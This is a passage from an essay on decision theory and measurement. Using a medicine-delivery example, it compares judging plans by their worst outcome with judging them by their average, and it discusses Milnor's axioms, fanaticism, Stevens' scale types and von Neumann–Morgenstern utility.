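A defender can reply that −50 is already supposed to include everything that matters ethically about the terrible outcome, such as the suffering, the injustice and the fact that nobody can undo it. Adding a penalty because the outcome is terrible would count the same badness twice. If −50 seems too mild, the defender can assign a lower number. At −60 the two plans have the same average, and below that the plan with a certain 3 has the higher average.

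This is a good answer to a critic who has underestimated how bad the outcome is. But it doesn't adequately answer a critic who accepts −50, knows that the drop from 10 to −50 is six times the step from 0 to 10, and still finds a one-in-ten chance of it too risky. The defender could choose the number to reflect which gambles she would take, as utilities do in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. But then judging by the average would match her preferences by construction, and the number would no longer measure only how bad the outcome is.

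Varying the odds is more effective. If the terrible outcome has probability q and the plan otherwise yields 10, the average is 10 − 60q, which is more than 3 whenever q is below about 11.7 per cent. At 10 per cent the risky plan's average is only slightly higher than 3, so it is not surprising that people hesitate. A critic who would take the gamble at one in a million already accepts that good possibilities can compensate for a terrible one, and disagrees only about how much good is enough. If the critic would refuse however small q is, they have returned to maximin and still have to explain Harsanyi's flight to Chicago.

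Some of the unease may arise because exposing a person to the −50 may wrong her if she never agreed to the risk and has nothing to gain from it. Zhao excludes such cases by considering only choices in which no option breaks a moral constraint. A defender who wants to include them can instead lower the outcomes' values to account for the wrong, but she has to lower all ten, because the officer imposes the risk even when nothing goes wrong. Subtracting 2 from each outcome reduces the average from 4 to 2, which makes the certain 3 the better choice.

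Repeating the choice helps less here than it did with the trucks. After 100 such choices, the risky plan still has about a 30 per cent chance of a lower total than taking the certain 3 every time. That chance falls to 5 per cent only after roughly 900 choices, which may be more than a person makes in a lifetime.

### How many outcomes are there?

The truck's equal-weight average depends on how the officer lists the outcomes, although the minimum is 0 in every case. If she lists the failure of the bridge as two outcomes, the average falls from 3 to 2. If she instead splits the good outcome into "whole village treated, driver stays the night" and "whole village treated, driver goes home", each worth 6, she has {0, 6, 6} and the average rises to 4.

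John Milnor made this kind of sensitivity into a formal test. In *Games Against Nature* (1951, published as a book chapter in 1954), he studied rules for choice under ignorance through the axioms they satisfy or violate. In the usual layout, each row of a table is an option and each column is a possible state of the world. Column duplication is the axiom that adding a copy of an existing column should not change the choice. To keep the table small, suppose the current is now steady and the boat is certain to achieve 2.5.

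| | Bridge fails at near end | Bridge fails at far end | Bridge holds | Worst value | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Boat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The truck averages 3 and beats the boat when failure has one column, but averages 2 and loses when failure has two. Equal-weight averaging therefore violates the axiom, while puristic evaluation satisfies it because the worst values are the same in both tables. The economist Ken Binmore considers this violation a decisive objection to Laplace's principle, since a person who knows nothing about the states has no reason to treat two copies of one state as two equally probable states.

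Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that the objection proves too much, because every plausible rule has the same fault. The proof starts with two states and two plans. Plan X is worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and plan Y is worth 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. A person with no information about the states should rank X and Y equally. The proof then splits state 2 into two copies and adds a plan Z.

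| | State 1 | State 2, first copy | State 2, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If neither copies nor the presence of Z makes a difference, then X and Y are still equally good. So are Y and Z, because swapping the values in the two outer columns turns one into the other. X and Z must then be equally good, even though Z is at least as good as X in every state and better in one.

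No rule therefore has every desired property. Puristic evaluation violates dominance, as in the leaflet example, where it assigns the value 1 to all three plans. Averaging satisfies dominance but is sensitive to counting.

No way of limiting that sensitivity is fully satisfactory. Counting each distinct value only once would give X and Z the same average, 1.5, which violates dominance. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably cause an explosion in the number of states. Sinn applies the principle of insufficient reason in stages. The officer first gives "holds" and "fails" one half each, and then divides the half for failure equally between the near end and the far end. The truck's average stays at 3 however many ways of failing she thinks of. This works well when the possibilities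 have a natural order of division. But if she starts by asking whether the bridge is sound, worn or rotten, and only a sound bridge would hold, the average is 2.

### A bonus that comes whatever you do

Another of these axioms, column linearity, counts against the minimum. It requires that the choice stay the same if the same amount is added to every entry in one column. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls this "bonus invariance", because a gift or penalty from nature that arrives whatever you do should not affect what you do. Suppose a neighbouring district promises to send doctors if the bridge fails, and they would improve the outcome of either plan by 3. Under this axiom, the promise should not change which plan is chosen.

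| | Bridge fails | Bridge holds | Worst value | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, no doctors | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Boat, no doctors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Truck, doctors if bridge fails | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Boat, doctors if bridge fails | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The truck's average is 0.5 higher than the boat's with or without the doctors. Under puristic evaluation, the officer sends the truck if there are doctors and the boat if there are none.

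Column linearity supports an argument for averaging. In the case without doctors, it lets us subtract 2.5 from both entries in the column where the bridge holds. The truck is then worth 0 and 3.5, and the boat 2.5 and 0. Since the officer knows nothing about the bridge, the boat's row is as good as a row with 0 and 2.5. The truck's row dominates that row, so she should send the truck. The same steps work for any pair of options with two states. Anyone who accepts column linearity, dominance and equal treatment of the states, and whose rankings are transitive and unaffected by extra options, has to rank such options by their equal-weight average.

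A cautious person can reasonably refuse, however, because the doctors are a form of insurance, and it is sensible to take more risks when insured. The officer who averages square roots also switches from the boat to the truck when the doctors are added. Without them she gets about 1.22 for the truck and 1.58 for the boat, and with them 2.09 and 1.96. So the axiom rules out moderate caution as well as maximin, and people who care about risk for its own sake need not accept it for ethical values. It is easier to accept in Milnor's own setting, where, as Sinn notes, the entries are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which already reflect the person's attitude to risk.

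### Extreme values

An average depends on the size of each outcome as well as its probability, so one unlikely but enormous outcome can outweigh everything else. Zhao describes an eccentric donor who offers either to vaccinate ten children for certain or to toss a fair coin until it lands tails. If he tosses the coin, he will vaccinate one child if tails comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. If there is no limit to the number of children, the expected number vaccinated is infinite. If there are only about 8.4 million children (2²³), it is 12.5, which is still more than ten. Yet the gamble has only a 1 in 16 chance of vaccinating more than ten children. Games that open with at least ten heads contribute 7.5 of the expected 12.5, although their probability is only 1 in 1,024.

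*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar kind of domination, but between rival moral theories rather than possible outcomes. Each theory scores the available actions, and the agent weights those scores by its credence, or confidence, in each theory. In the paper's example, a firefighting robot has time to attend to one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has an even chance of containing four people. A utilitarian theory, with credence 0.99, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A theory based on strict duties, with credence 0.01, scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so a theory in which the robot has almost no confidence makes it choose the right room, which maximin would also choose.

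They call a rule fanatical if, whatever theories and actions the agent starts with, someone could add new theories of low total credence that determine the final ranking by themselves. If this remains true however low that total credence is, the rule is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager. They prove that expected choiceworthiness (the credence-weighted average) and maximin are both Pascalian.

To change the ranking by average outcome, the proof adds one theory with credence k and lists the actions in a new order, with a different action on top. The new theory gives the action in place i from the bottom a score of i × m/k. Multiplying by the credence cancels the k, so the theory adds i × m to that action's average. If m is larger than any gap between the old averages, the new averages follow the new order. For maximin, the added theory scores every action below the lowest score that any old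 theory gave, so its scores become the minimums, whatever its credence. The published proof has the new theory demote the wrong action, but the proof works if the theory demotes the one that maximin originally ranked first. A wildly optimistic theory can dominate the average but has no effect on the minimum.

The algebra is the same for outcomes, with probabilities in place of credences, but the result is less alarming. Rival theories have no obvious common scale, so Szabo and colleagues have to assume one. Without it, a theory might dominate just because its supporters write their scores in thousands. The officer, however, values all her outcomes herself, on a single scale. For a one-in-a-million disaster to cancel the truck's lead in the original example, she would have to value it at about −500,000, where treating the whole village is worth 6. If she does think an outcome is that bad,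 letting it decide is not fanatical. Under puristic evaluation, a remote accident can decide the choice even when it is much less bad than that, as the drownings did.

She could also limit the scale. If no outcome is worth more than 1,000 or less than −1,000, a one-in-a-million possibility can never change an average by more than 0.002. But the limit gives the very worst outcomes almost the same value. If losing one city is worth −990, losing every city on Earth can be worth no less than −1,000. Someone who averages those values, with 0 for losing none, would accept a 98 per cent chance of losing every city to avoid the certain loss of one.

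## What an interval scale permits

The officer needs to know more than the order of her outcomes to rank plans by their averages. How much more she needs to know depends on which changes to her numbers would alter the ranking.

### Four kinds of scale

The usual classification of scales grew out of a dispute about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone can measure human sensation. Its members still disagreed when they published their final report in 1940, mainly about what "measurement" means. Stevens was a psychologist who had helped devise the loudness scale they argued about. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and argued that different rules produce different kinds of scale. Each of his four types requires all the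 judgements required by the types above it in this table.

| Scale | What someone must be able to judge | Permitted change of the numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | whether two things are the same | any one-to-one replacement | football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | which of two things is greater | any strictly increasing change | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | whether two differences are equal | v becomes av + b, with a positive | degrees Celsius, calendar dates |
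| Ratio | whether two ratios are equal | v becomes av, with a positive | length, weight |

A change is strictly increasing if higher numbers always stay higher. For example, squaring is strictly increasing for numbers from 0 upwards. Neither puristic nor liberal evaluation can use a nominal scale, because such a scale doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse.

Stevens held that a statistic suits a scale only if it stays the same, in the relevant sense, under every change of the numbers that the scale permits. Later writers applied this test to statements, calling a comparison meaningful if no permitted change alters whether it is true. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, give the example that a mouse weighs more than an elephant, which is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. A comparison that is meaningful in this technical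 sense may be false or unimportant.

They also give an example where comparing averages fails. European rules sort sparkling wines into classes from driest to sweetest. Suppose we code each class by its upper limit of sugar, and two wineries have produced five bottles each. The first winery's bottles have the codes 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, and the second's have 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50. The first winery has the higher average, 14.6 against 14.2. If we square every code, the classes keep their order, but the averages become 305.8 and 534.2, so the second winery now has the higher one. We therefore can't tell from the classes alone which winery makes sweeter wine on average. We could tell by measuring the sugar in each bottle, because grams per litre are on a ratio scale.

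### Two short proofs

Ranking sequences by their worst outcome gives the same order after any strictly increasing change to the values. Let f be such a change, and let m and k be the minimum values of sequences S and T. Every outcome of S has a value of at least m, so its new value is at least f(m), and the new minimum of S is f(m). Likewise, the new minimum of T is f(k). Since f preserves order, f(m) is greater than f(k) exactly when m is greater than k, so the ranking stays the same, including any ties.

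The proof requires the officer to apply the same change to the outcomes of both plans. If one colleague had scored the truck's outcomes and another the boat's, each on their own scale, no one could say which plan's worst outcome was worse. Even puristic evaluation needs a single ranking of the outcomes of all the plans.

Rankings by the mean survive every change from v to av + b with a positive. Suppose S has outcomes with values v₁, …, vₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let M be its average. After the change, the average is

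p₁(av₁ + b) + … + pₙ(avₙ + b) = a(p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ) + b(p₁ + … + pₙ) = aM + b,

because the probabilities add up to 1. If T had the average N, it now has aN + b. Since a is positive, aM + b is greater than aN + b exactly when M was greater than N. Equal weights of 1/n also add up to 1, so the proof covers both versions of liberal evaluation, and S and T may have different numbers of outcomes.

Dietrich and List (2026) describe the same property in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, which studies how a group should combine its members' estimates. If experts estimate a temperature in Celsius, averaging the estimates and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first and then averaging. Earthquake severity is different if the choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary, because averages on the two scales can rank earthquakes differently.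 To illustrate, suppose each step on a logarithmic scale stands for ten times as much shaking. Two experts rate one earthquake at 4 and 8, and both rate another at 7. The second has the higher average on this scale, 7 against 6, but in units of shaking the first averages about 50 million and the second only 10 million.

If the officer may face gambles with any probabilities, only changes of the form av + b preserve every ranking by average. For example, an outcome worth 2 ties with a gamble that offers a one-third chance of 6 and a two-thirds chance of 0. The change must preserve this tie, so the new number for the 2 has to lie a third of the way from the new number for the 0 to the new number for the 6. Similar gambles fix the position of every other outcome. Once the officer has chosen new numbers for her worst and best outcomes, those two choices determine a and b, and therefore all the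 other numbers.

### Recoding the truck and the boat

The first row of this table has the officer's original values. In the second row, she keeps the order of the outcomes but moves the two boat outcomes closer to the top. In the third, she doubles every original value and adds 10.

| | Medicine lost | Boat next morning | Boat by evening | Whole village treated | Average, truck | Average, boat | Worst, truck | Worst, boat |
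|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Same order, new gaps | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2v + 10 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 15 | 10 | 14 |

The boat has the better worst outcome in every row. The truck has the better average in the first and third rows, and the boat has the better average in the second. If the officer's values are only ordinal, the first two rows are equivalent, and she has no reason to prefer the first, where the truck has the better average. If her values are on an interval scale, the second row does not match her judgment, because it makes the step from "lost" to "next morning" four times as large as the step from "evening" to "whole village", when she originally judged it to be two-thirds as large.

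Comparing these two plans doesn't require a full interval scale. With even chances, the truck has the higher average exactly when 0 + 6 is greater than 2 + 3, or equivalently, when 6 − 3 is greater than 2 − 0. So the officer only has to judge whether the improvement from a boat by evening to a cure for the whole village is greater than the improvement from losing the medicine to a boat next morning. If it is, she can rank the truck first by its average without knowing how much greater it is. She needs a full interval scale to average over arbitrary outcomes and probabilities.

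An interval scale also limits what she can say about the result. The truck's score is 20 per cent higher than the boat's on the original numbers (3 against 2.5) but less than 7 per cent higher after the change (16 against 15), so she can't say that the truck is 20 per cent better. She can still say that the truck's lead is half the step from a boat next morning to a boat by evening, because the lead and the step are 0.5 and 1 on the original numbers and 1 and 2 after the change.

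### When order is enough for an average

Some rankings by average hold under every strictly increasing recoding. If S dominates T, S has the higher average, and it still does after such a recoding because the comparison at every rank stays the same. The truck's average is therefore higher with the dosage leaflet than without it, whatever numbers the officer assigns, as long as they keep the outcomes in order.

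Without dominance, there is no such guarantee. Suppose each sequence has n equally likely outcomes and T is better at the k-th rank from the bottom. The officer can choose a recoding that puts every value up to S's k-th outcome close to 0 and every value from T's k-th outcome upwards close to 1. At least n − k + 1 of T's outcomes are then close to 1, while at most n − k of S's outcomes are above the group close to 0. If she puts the two groups close enough to 0 and 1, T has the higher average. For example, the boat's worst outcome is better than the truck's, so she could recode 0, 2, 3 and 6 as 0, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, which gives the boat an average of 0.985 and the truck an average of 0.5.

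The same idea works with unequal probabilities. S has the higher average under every increasing recoding if, for every level of value, it has at least as good a chance as T of reaching that level, and a better chance for at least one level. The road with one weak bridge meets this condition when compared with the road with three, because both roads end in 0 or 6 and the first gives a better chance of 6.

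An officer who can only rank the outcomes therefore does not have to judge by the worst one alone. Her ranking and the probabilities are enough to justify handing over the leaflet and taking the safer road, in two cases where puristic evaluation gives a tie. But this method leaves many pairs unranked, including the truck and the boat.

### Averages and totals

On an interval scale, the evaluator may subtract the same number from every value. This can change how totals rank sequences with different numbers of outcomes, but not how averages rank them. Suppose one sequence has two outcomes worth 3 each and another has a single outcome worth 5. The first has the higher total, 6 against 5, and the second has the higher average, 5 against 3. Subtracting 4 from every value makes the first sequence's outcomes worth −1 each and the second's worth 1. The totals are now −2 and 1, so their ranking has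 reversed. The averages are now −1 and 1, so the second sequence still has the higher average.

Adding b to every value raises an average by b, but it raises a total by b for each outcome, so a sequence with two outcomes gains 2b and a sequence with one gains b. If both sequences have the same number of outcomes, their ranking by total stays the same. Otherwise it can change, so comparing totals requires a scale whose zero isn't arbitrary, such as a ratio scale. Dividing by the number of outcomes is acceptable even though an interval scale doesn't support ratios of values. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the divisor is a count, not a value on the scale, so a change of units does not affect it.

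Probability-weighted sums can fail in the same way if someone leaves out part of the probability. Suppose the officer lists everything that could happen to the truck, but for the boat she sets aside a one-in-ten chance of "something else" without giving it a value. She splits the remaining 0.9 equally between the two boat outcomes. The truck's sum is 3 and the boat's is 2.25. If she subtracts 10 from every value, the sums become −7 and −6.75, which puts the boat ahead. The weights have to add up to 1 for every plan, so she must either give "something else" a value or divide each boat weight by 0.9.

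### Cut-offs at zero

An interval scale is not enough to support the rule "permit any plan with an average above zero", because the zero point on such a scale is, according to Stevens, a matter of convention or convenience. The officer's original averages, 3 and 2.5, are both above zero. If she subtracts 4 from every value, they become −1 and −1.5, and the rule forbids both plans, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Puristic evaluation has the same difficulty, since the boat's worst value changes from 2 to −2.

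A cut-off can still work after a change of scale if it refers to an outcome instead of a number. The officer might permit any plan whose average is at least the value of the boat arriving next morning. That value is 2 on the original numbers and 14 after the change to 2v + 10, and both plans pass on either scale. If she judges plans by their worst outcome, she only needs to rank the outcomes, since she is checking that none is worse than the boat arriving next morning. If she wants to use zero as the cut-off, she has to decide what it stands for, such as the state of the village if nobody does anything, and keep that meaning fixed.

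### What follows for the two rules

Even if ethical values lie on an interval scale, the case for judging plans by their averages needs further premises, such as Milnor's column linearity or Zhao's appeal to the long run, and a cautious person can dispute those. Rankings by the worst outcome are just as meaningful on an interval scale as on an ordinal one, because every change from v to av + b, where a > 0, is strictly increasing and so preserves order.

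Puristic evaluation ignores how much better one outcome is than another, so an advocate of averaging may object that it wastes information. But available information isn't always relevant. For example, the officer also knows the colour of the truck. The size of a benefit is much more plausibly relevant than the colour, but that is an ethical claim, which doesn't follow from the theory of measurement.

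Even if ethical values are only ordinal, it doesn't follow that we have to judge plans by their worst outcome. Dietrich and List discuss a family of rules that need only an order, each of which picks the value at a fixed position, such as the lowest, the highest or the median. Having only an order rules out averaging as a general method but leaves the choice among the other rules open. An interval scale allows more rules, including some that mix the worst outcome with the average.

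Averaging in general therefore needs an interval scale, but such a scale neither forbids puristic evaluation nor obliges anyone to average.

### Football numbers

Not everyone accepts that averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless. Stevens wrote that most of the scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, nobody should take means on them. But he gave the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. He added that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

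The best-known attack on his restrictions is Lord's comic story *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), in which a retired professor sells two-digit cloth numbers to football players from a vending machine. The first-year team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low. The professor consults a statistician, who calculates that the machine's original stock had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16. The team's numbers average 50.3. With 1,600 numbers, that shortfall is ten times what chance would typically produce, so somebody has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that football numbers are only labels and can't be added. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" and behave the same way regardless.

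The conclusion about the machine seems sound, although it relies on an average of labels. In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) argue that this average measures the machine's bias towards low numbers on an interval scale. The numbers are labels when they are used to tell players apart, but the statistician's conclusion is about the bias, not the players, and people can compare amounts of bias. The story is therefore compatible with Stevens's rule, as long as we ask which property the conclusion is about. They also report that Lord published a follow-up a year later, in which he accepted that someone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property to hold regardless of the choice of scale should use methods that need only the order.

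The officer is asking about the ethical value of plans. She can average 0 and 6, but to draw a conclusion about the plans from the result, she needs the gaps between the numbers to correspond to something in the outcomes.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) make a more practical case in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They argue that real data often don't fit neatly into the four types, and that forbidden statistics have proved useful in science and decision-making. They quote the statistician John Tukey, who asked what knowledge is not ultimately based on some approximation. This is a reasonable defence where researchers can check their results against something else. Lord's professor could keep drawing samples from his machine, and only two of about a billion had means as far from 54.3 as the team's. The officer has no similar test. If she averages ordinal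 values and sends the truck, she can find out later whether the bridge held, but not whether her average identified the ethically better plan.

She can still use Tukey's point about approximation. She may know more than the order of her outcomes without knowing the exact gaps between them. She can calculate the averages using every set of numbers that seems reasonable to her. If the truck always has the higher average, her conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the exact gaps. If the ranking changes, she has learned which gap she needs to think harder about.

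### Search engines and salaries

A recent version of the dispute concerns how to score search engines. One common measure gives a search 1 point if the first result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant result comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. Researchers then average these scores over many searches. The computer scientist Norbert Fuhr objected that the measure treats the drop from first place to second as equal to the drop from second place to finding no relevant result at all. With Ferrante and Ferro, he proposed replacing each score with its position in the ranking of all possible scores, which makes the steps equal. They tried this on several measures and standard test collections, and on average it changed about a quarter of the verdicts on which search systems differed significantly.

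Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defends the original scores. He imagines a university with four ranks of professor, paid $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the steps in pay are unequal, but the university can still calculate that its ten professors earn $825 a week on average, because it actually pays those amounts. Moffat argues that turning ranks into numbers is legitimate if something outside the calculation determines the numbers. He agrees that an average means little if the person calculating it was free to pick any numbers, since other numbers could have given a different result.

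Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) answer in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that Moffat has confused meaningfulness with plausibility. They argue that a good reason for choosing certain numbers does not show that conclusions drawn from them still hold after every permitted change to those numbers. They also insist that an interval scale requires equally spaced steps and deny that the salaries form such a scale.

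They are right about the meaning of "meaningful", but Moffat is more convincing on spacing. Equal steps are useful for building a scale, as when a thermometer maker marks off equal expansions of the liquid, but the things measured can lie anywhere on it. The proof for averages assumed only that the permitted changes have the form av + b, so it works for values of 0, 2, 3 and 6 as well as for evenly spaced ones. Salaries in dollars pass the test because converting them to another currency multiplies them all by the same amount.

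Using positions in place of values would be a poor solution for the officer. Her four outcomes would become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the truck and the boat would tie with an average of 2.5. If she then thought of an outcome better than the boat arriving by evening but worse than treating the whole village, treating the whole village would move from 4 to 5. The truck's average would rise to 3 and the boat's would stay at 2.5, even if neither plan could lead to the new outcome. The gap between two positions depends only on how many outcomes are listed between them, and the officer has no reason to think that ethical value increases by the same amount at each step.

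Moffat's condition is more useful in ethics, but it is harder to meet than it looks. A relief agency could score each outcome by the years of life it saves. The average would then be a meaningful number of years, determined by something outside the calculation. But equal increases in years saved might not be equal increases in ethical value. Moffat makes the same distinction between pay and well-being when he notes that a $50 rise might add as much to a junior professor's well-being as a $100 rise adds to a better-paid colleague's. He also thinks that conference organisers may average referees' scores if they fix the numbers in advance on principles they can defend. An agency could do the same for plans, which would make the procedure fair by stopping staff from adjusting the numbers to favour a plan they already liked. But the averages would show which plan is ethically better only if the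 gaps between the agency's numbers matched real differences in ethical value.

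## Whether ethical values can have an interval scale

A person can try to establish the gaps between ethical values by considering gambles between outcomes, or by comparing the differences directly.

### Measuring value with gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the gamble method in the 1940s. The health officer first assigns 0 to her worst outcome, losing the medicine, and 1 to her best, a fully treated village. To value the boat's arrival next morning, she compares getting that outcome for certain with a gamble that treats the whole village with probability p and otherwise loses the medicine. She prefers the gamble if p is nearly 1 and the late boat if p is nearly 0. The value of the late boat is the probability at which she finds the two equally good. Suppose this is 1/3, and the same procedure gives 1/2 for the boat that arrives by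 evening. Her four outcomes then have the values 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which are her original values divided by 6.

The method works only if her rankings meet some conditions. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* lists three that are together equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. L, M and N stand for any gambles, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a gamble with only one result.

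- Order: she can rank any two gambles, with ties allowed, and her rankings are transitive.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some gamble between L and N is better than M, and some other gamble between L and N is worse than M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then a chance of L, with N otherwise, is better than the same chance of M, with N otherwise.

Order lets her arrange the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity ensures that a probability like the 1/3 exists, since without it her preference might switch without passing through a tie. Independence lets her replace an outcome in a plan with the gamble that is exactly as good. The boat is equally likely to arrive in the evening or the next morning, so after the replacement it is as good as a gamble that treats the whole village with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 5/12. The truck is already such a gamble,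 with probability 1/2. Both plans now have the same two possible outcomes, and the good one is more likely with the truck.

These two probabilities are also the averages of the new values. The same steps work for any plans, so everyone who satisfies the three conditions ranks plans by the average of some set of numbers. The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary, and any other choice would replace each value v with av + b. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, a book about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, accept this as a way for a theory to have an interval scale, provided the theory ranks all options, including gambles, and satisfies the axioms.

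### The missing probability

A follower of puristic evaluation (a purist) cannot complete the procedure. Suppose a gamble has a 999,999 in a million chance of treating the whole village. The medicine might still be lost, so she gives the gamble the value of that outcome and ranks it below the late boat. She does the same for every probability p below 1. When p is 1, the whole village is certain to be treated, and she ranks that above the late boat. No value of p makes the two options equal for her, so the procedure cannot give the late boat a number.

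Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be better than the middle one, but the purist ranks no such gamble above it. She also violates independence. Lehmann points out that maximin ranks two gambles equally if they have the same chance of the same worst outcome, however much their other outcomes differ, which is why the purist is indifferent to the dosage leaflet.

Lehmann also describes a more discriminating kind of maximin, which compares the worst outcomes first and, if they are the same, compares their probabilities. This would make the officer prefer the road with one weak bridge to the road with three. It would still give her no reason to hand over the leaflet, and it still violates continuity and independence.

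Violating continuity is not always foolish. In Lehmann's example, a patient will die within weeks without an operation. The operation will either give her a long and happy life or kill her on the table. The axioms imply that at some chance of success she should be indifferent between having the operation and declining it. But she might think a long life so much better than a few weeks that she would accept any chance of success above zero, and Lehmann argues that nobody can dismiss this outright as irrational. A purist violates continuity in the opposite direction, refusing the operation even if it almost never fails, because death on the table is the worst outcome. This refusal is much harder to defend, for the same reason as refusing the job in Chicago.

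That is an objection to the purist's rule, however, and the gamble method adds nothing to it. Anyone who accepts all three axioms already ranks plans by an average, although none of the axioms mentions one. The purist has to accept something very close to averaging before the method yields any numbers, so a defender of liberal evaluation can't use it to show her that she has an interval scale and is ignoring it.

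The framework in *Maximin Safety* (2015) values known chances by expected utility and applies maximin only across unknown states, as in Wald's rule. An officer who is cautious only about unknown chances can therefore measure her outcomes by imagining draws from an urn whose contents she knows, and still judge an uninspected bridge by the worst state it might be in.

### What the numbers measure

The officer who averages the square roots of her values satisfies all three axioms. She agrees that the outcomes are worth 0, 2, 3 and 6, but because she is cautious, she would need a 58 per cent chance of a treated village, rather than 33 per cent, to give up a guaranteed late boat. The gamble method therefore gives her outcomes the values 0, 0.58, 0.71 and 1, and with these values the boat has the higher average, 0.64 against 0.5. There is a long dispute, which began with Harsanyi, over whether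 0.58 measures how good the late boat is or a mixture of its goodness and her dislike of risk.

Harsanyi wanted to show that the overall goodness of a situation is the sum of how well off each person is. One of his arguments, the Aggregation Theorem, starts from rankings of gambles by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall. Greaves lists the theorem's three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each person's ranking satisfies the axioms and that the overall ranking does too. The third is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Under these conditions, each person's numbers from the gamble method, with suitably chosen units, add up to a measure of overall goodness. To reach utilitarianism,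 Harsanyi also had to assume that each person's numbers measure her well-being.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark rejected that assumption. The theorem shows that the averages of *some* set of numbers represent a ranking of gambles, but numbers that are not averages can represent the same ranking. For example, squaring each plan's average leaves the order of the plans unchanged when no average is negative. The ranking alone therefore does not show that the averages measure how good things are. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers two replies to this objection that use measurement theory. He thinks that one, by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse, correctly identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but gives no compelling ethical reason to treat the numbers as more than ordinal. The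 other, by Broome alone, relies on judgments about the strength of preferences in addition to the axioms.

Greaves defends Harsanyi against critics who assume that "well-being" already referred to one definite quantity, which the numbers derived from gambles might not match. She argues that before decision theory the word was probably indeterminate between several quantities that put lives in the same order but spaced them differently. If so, Harsanyi could legitimately choose a spacing and then ask whether utilitarianism was true given that choice.

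If "ethical value" is indeterminate in the same way, there are two equally good descriptions of the square-root officer. On one, the late boat is worth 2 out of 6 and she is cautious, while on the other it is worth about 3.5 out of 6 and she is neutral about risk. Liberal evaluation would then be true by definition for anyone who satisfies the axioms, and much less interesting as a claim. She would still really disagree with the purist, because no choice of numbers turns the purist's ranking of gambles into a ranking by averages. To show that caution is more than a choice of words, we would need a way to measure differences in value without using gambles.

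### Comparing differences directly

David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky describe such a method in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), the standard work on the mathematics of scales. It starts from judgments about the size of steps between outcomes, such as "the step from a lost consignment to a late boat is smaller than the step from an evening boat to a treated village". The main conditions, in everyday terms, are these:

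- She can rank any two steps by size, and these rankings are transitive.
- Reversing two steps reverses their order, so if one improvement is larger than another, undoing it is a larger loss.
- Steps add up consistently. If the step from a to b is at least as large as the step from d to e, and the step from b to c is at least as large as the step from e to f, then the step from a to c is at least as large as the step from d to f.
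- Within any larger step, she can find an outcome that marks off a step equal to a given smaller one, starting from either end.
- A finite number of equal steps, however small, is enough to cross any gap. This is the Archimedean condition.

If the conditions hold, she can assign numbers whose differences match her ranking of the steps, and those numbers form an interval scale. To find them, she would look for outcomes that divide the difference in value between a lost consignment and a treated village into equal steps. She might consider deliveries that reach one street, then two, and adjust them until each adds as much value as the last. If there are six steps, and the late boat is as good as the outcome after two and the evening boat as good as the outcome after three, she has her original 0, 2, 3 and 6. Four outcomes alone would be too few, so the method needs many imagined ones.

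This procedure doesn't use probabilities. A purist can agree that the step from a late boat to a treated village is twice the step from a lost consignment to a late boat, and still send the boat because its worst outcome is better. The difference method therefore neither presupposes nor supports averaging.

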